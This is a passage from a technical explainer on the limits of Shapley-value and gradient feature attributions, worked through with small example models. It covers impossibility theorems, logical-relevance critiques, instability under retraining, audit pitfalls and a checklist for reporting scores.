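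SHAP with marginal removal has both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along the line from a baseline to the input.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two claims about the model near the input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". The user's worst-case chance for a claim is their lowest chance of being right about any model for which that claim is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two worst-case chances add up to at most 1, a total the user could also reach by tossing a coin, with 1/2 for each claim.

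The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its actual value, with some of the baseline distribution lying outside the interval the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour under test inside that interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their scores do show which way the output moves.

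Three models, each with a single input feature, show how the proof works. The input is 3, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values between 2 and 4.

| Model | Formula below 2 | Formula from 2 upwards | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 + x/2$ | $x$ | 1 | 3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | $1 + 3x/2$ | $6 - x$ | 1 | 3 | +2 | −1 |
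| C | $5 - 3x/2$ | $x$ | 5 | 3 | −2 | +1 |

Models A and B have the same prediction, base value and score, but they respond in opposite ways to an increase in the feature. The scores of models A and C have opposite signs even though the two models are identical throughout the interval. We can give the feature any score by changing the line below 2, without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

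Bilodeau and colleagues blame both the completeness requirement and the reliance on a baseline. In this example, the baseline alone is enough to cause the problem. If we add other features that the models ignore, the original feature's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition. The Banzhaf value and single removal, which don't satisfy completeness in general, therefore give the same scores of +2, +2 and −2.

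The theorem does not cover conditional removal when features are correlated, because a feature's score can then depend on features that the model ignores. Conditional removal still does little to avoid the theorem's conclusion, since it is the same as marginal removal when the features are independent.

Running the models at $x = 4$ settles the question, because A outputs 4 and B outputs 2. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly like this, and prove that it works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model reacts to a watermark of ten pixels. About 20,000 runs would detect a reaction of the specified size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

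### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores are misleading in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first examine the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of cases when the average of $X^n$ over the baseline distribution is between 1/2 and 1.

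That condition isn't sufficient as printed. When $n = 2$ and $X^2$ averages 0.6, the signs differ in about 30% of cases if $X$ averages 0, but in only about 8% if $X$ averages 0.7. The result holds whenever $X$ averages zero or less.

Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, took 20 test examples per network, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They used the outputs to determine whether increasing the feature was better than decreasing it, and whether the output varied unusually much. They then tried to predict the better direction from the feature's score, and whether the variation was unusually large from the score's size.

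SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the slope itself, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages slopes at nearby points) sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

One reply is that these experiments test SHAP on a question it wasn't designed to answer. Models A and B both output 2 more at the input than at the baseline, and their scores correctly reflect this. Kumar and colleagues similarly read SHAP scores as explaining why the model gave this output rather than the average one. They object that the average may be an output that no real case could have. For instance, if a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the average might be 0.6, which no applicant can get. A single baseline avoids this problem if it is a real applicant, such as one the lender approved.

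The reply is sound, but it rules out many of the ways people use these scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. But a rule could also score near zero if it improves the measure in some combinations of rules and worsens it in others, because the score is an average.

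### Features that settle the prediction but score zero

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares the scores with a logical standard. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

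A model can use a feature that is irrelevant in this sense. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with four features that outputs 0 at (0, 0, 0, 0). Features 2, 3 and 4 form the only minimal sufficient set at that input, so feature 1 is irrelevant there. But the tree outputs 1 at (0, 0, 0, 1) and 0 at (1, 0, 0, 1), so feature 1 can affect the output once feature 4 has changed.

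Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The model has two features, each of which can be 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the value $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, but $x_2 = 1$ also allows an output of 3/2. Feature 1 is therefore relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

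Averaging over the missing features gives unshifted worths of 3/4 with no features, 1 with feature 1, 5/4 with feature 2 and 1 with both. The Shapley values are

$$\varphi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac54\right) = 0, \qquad \varphi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

The feature that settles the prediction scores 0, and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit. (Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs as equal if they differ by no more than 0.5. The example needs a smaller tolerance, since otherwise 3/2 counts as equal to 1 and feature 2 becomes sufficient too.)

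Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) generalise the example in *The Explanation Game*. If the outputs in the first two rows are $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores $\alpha$. Feature 2 can therefore be given any score by changing the model only for cases with $x_1 = 0$, which don't include the applicant. Using a single baseline doesn't solve the problem either. With the baseline (0, 0) and the outputs in the table, feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 1.

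These failures can occur without unusual output values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports them in simple functions, including cases where irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that, for every number of features above two or three, some Boolean functions (whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1) have such failures. They assume that the features are independent and that all inputs are equally likely. Their proof doesn't show how often trained models produce these failures.

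As with slopes, one can defend the scores as comparisons. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the average output from 3/4 to 5/4. Feature 1's score of zero is harder to defend to an applicant, because it comes from a gain of 1/4 in one order cancelling a loss of 1/4 in the other. Reporting the dividends would show the cancellation. They are 1/4 for feature 1, 1/2 for feature 2 and −1/2 for the pair.

### Changing the worth

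Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value and change the game. They replace the model with a function that outputs 1 wherever the model's output matches the one at the applicant's input, and 0 elsewhere. One of their games averages this function over the missing features. Another gives a coalition 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, which amounts to removing features by taking the lowest value of the new function. At (1, 1), the three games compare as follows:

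| | Average output | Share of cases with the same output | Sufficient (1) or not (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features present | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Feature 1 present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 present | 5/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of feature 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score of feature 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 gets the credit in both new games. Létoffé and colleagues prove that in the sufficiency game a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. This game also works for classes such as "cat" and "dog", which have no meaningful average.

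But the repair discards other information. Scores in the sufficiency game are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. They also depend on which outputs count as the same. Suppose each feature in the running example can take only its actual or baseline value. If only an output of 27 counts, all three features are necessary and each scores 1/3. If 25 also counts, features 2 and 3 are sufficient without feature 1, and the scores become 0, 1/2 and 1/2, even though feature 1 adds 2 to every coalition.

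The new scores can also be much harder to compute. For some kinds of logical circuits, a fast algorithm can compute the usual scores, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the sufficiency scores is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for them.

Their alternative, sSHAP, needs less computation and runs the ordinary SHAP software on the function that marks matching outputs. They tested it on every possible input to six small decision trees. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of the 112 cases, and sSHAP in none. This is encouraging, but previous critics of SHAP had built the trees to exhibit the problem, and sSHAP has no guarantee for other models.

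Marques-Silva and colleagues make the sufficiency game practical for larger models by checking sufficiency only on a sample of cases. On ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, the rankings of the most important features from their program, nuSHAP, and from SHAP agreed very little. They take this as evidence against SHAP, but the two scores measure different things, and the test had no independent standard for judging which ranking was better. Sampling also weakens the guarantee of sufficiency. If nobody else in the sample has an income close to the applicant's, income alone counts as sufficient, whatever the model does.

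### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A ranking of features can be right about one model and wrong about another that predicts equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and include every feature. Its core proof takes four lines, and the preprint reports that the formal version was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

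The conflict arises when two features are always equal. One training run can produce the model $x_1$ and another the model $x_2$, in which case marginal removal ranks feature 1 higher for the first model and feature 2 higher for the second. A single ranking for both models must either tie the features or be wrong about one of the models. A pointwise game describes only one model, so this is not a flaw in the game, but it is a reason for scientists not to treat one model's ranking as a finding about the world.

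### Auditors, developers and applicants

An auditor faces further problems, especially if the lender wants to hide something. Kumar and colleagues show what happens under conditional removal when a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. In the two-feature loan example, where income scored 20 and history 30, income adds 10 before history and 30 after it. If the table lists history twice, income enters before both copies in only a third of the orders, and its score becomes

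$$\tfrac13 \cdot 10 + \tfrac23 \cdot 30 \approx 23.3.$$

Each copy of history gets about 13.3. Suppose one copy is a sensitive attribute and the other is a seemingly neutral proxy for it. The sensitive attribute would get 30 in an audit that lists it without the proxy and 13.3 in an audit that lists both, although the predictions are the same.

Marginal removal instead makes it possible to build models whose explanations are misleading. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates by mixing rows. KernelSHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

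Kumar and colleagues also collected evidence about how people use explanations. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists in their study misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Passi and Jackson observed a corporate data science team and saw managers approve a model because its most important features matched their intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded the managers that models use complicated mathematics and don't process data as people do. Almost any list of scores could therefore have supported the model.

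Tests of whether explanations improve decisions were also discouraging. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people shown a transparent model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

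All four studies date from 2020 or earlier, and the last didn't test Shapley values. They are weak evidence about how people would do with better training or a clearer display. But they suggest that a method's mathematical properties are a poor guide to whether it helps its users, and that finding out requires testing users on the decision they have to make.

### What to report with the scores

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey conclude that studies should report the assumptions behind their scores, and propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest choosing the quantity to explain first, then the worth, then the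 scoring rule.

For a pointwise game, a reader needs at least:

- the explained quantity and its scale, such as log-odds or probability
- the list of players, including any groups or duplicate columns
- the removal operator, with the baseline or the rows of data it uses
- the constant $c$ and the prediction
- the scoring rule and, if the program estimated the scores, their likely error
- any large interactions, with the name of the index

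In the running example, such a report would give the output of 27, the baseline (1, 1, 1) with its output of 3, the Shapley values 2, 12 and 10, and the interaction of 12 between features 2 and 3. Since no other features interact, a reader can calculate all eight worths from these numbers, including those they couldn't calculate from the scores alone.

Even a complete account of the game does not include the model's output at new feature values. For example, an applicant thinking of raising feature 2 from 4 to 5 would have to run the model once more, at (3, 5, 5), to learn that the output would be 33.
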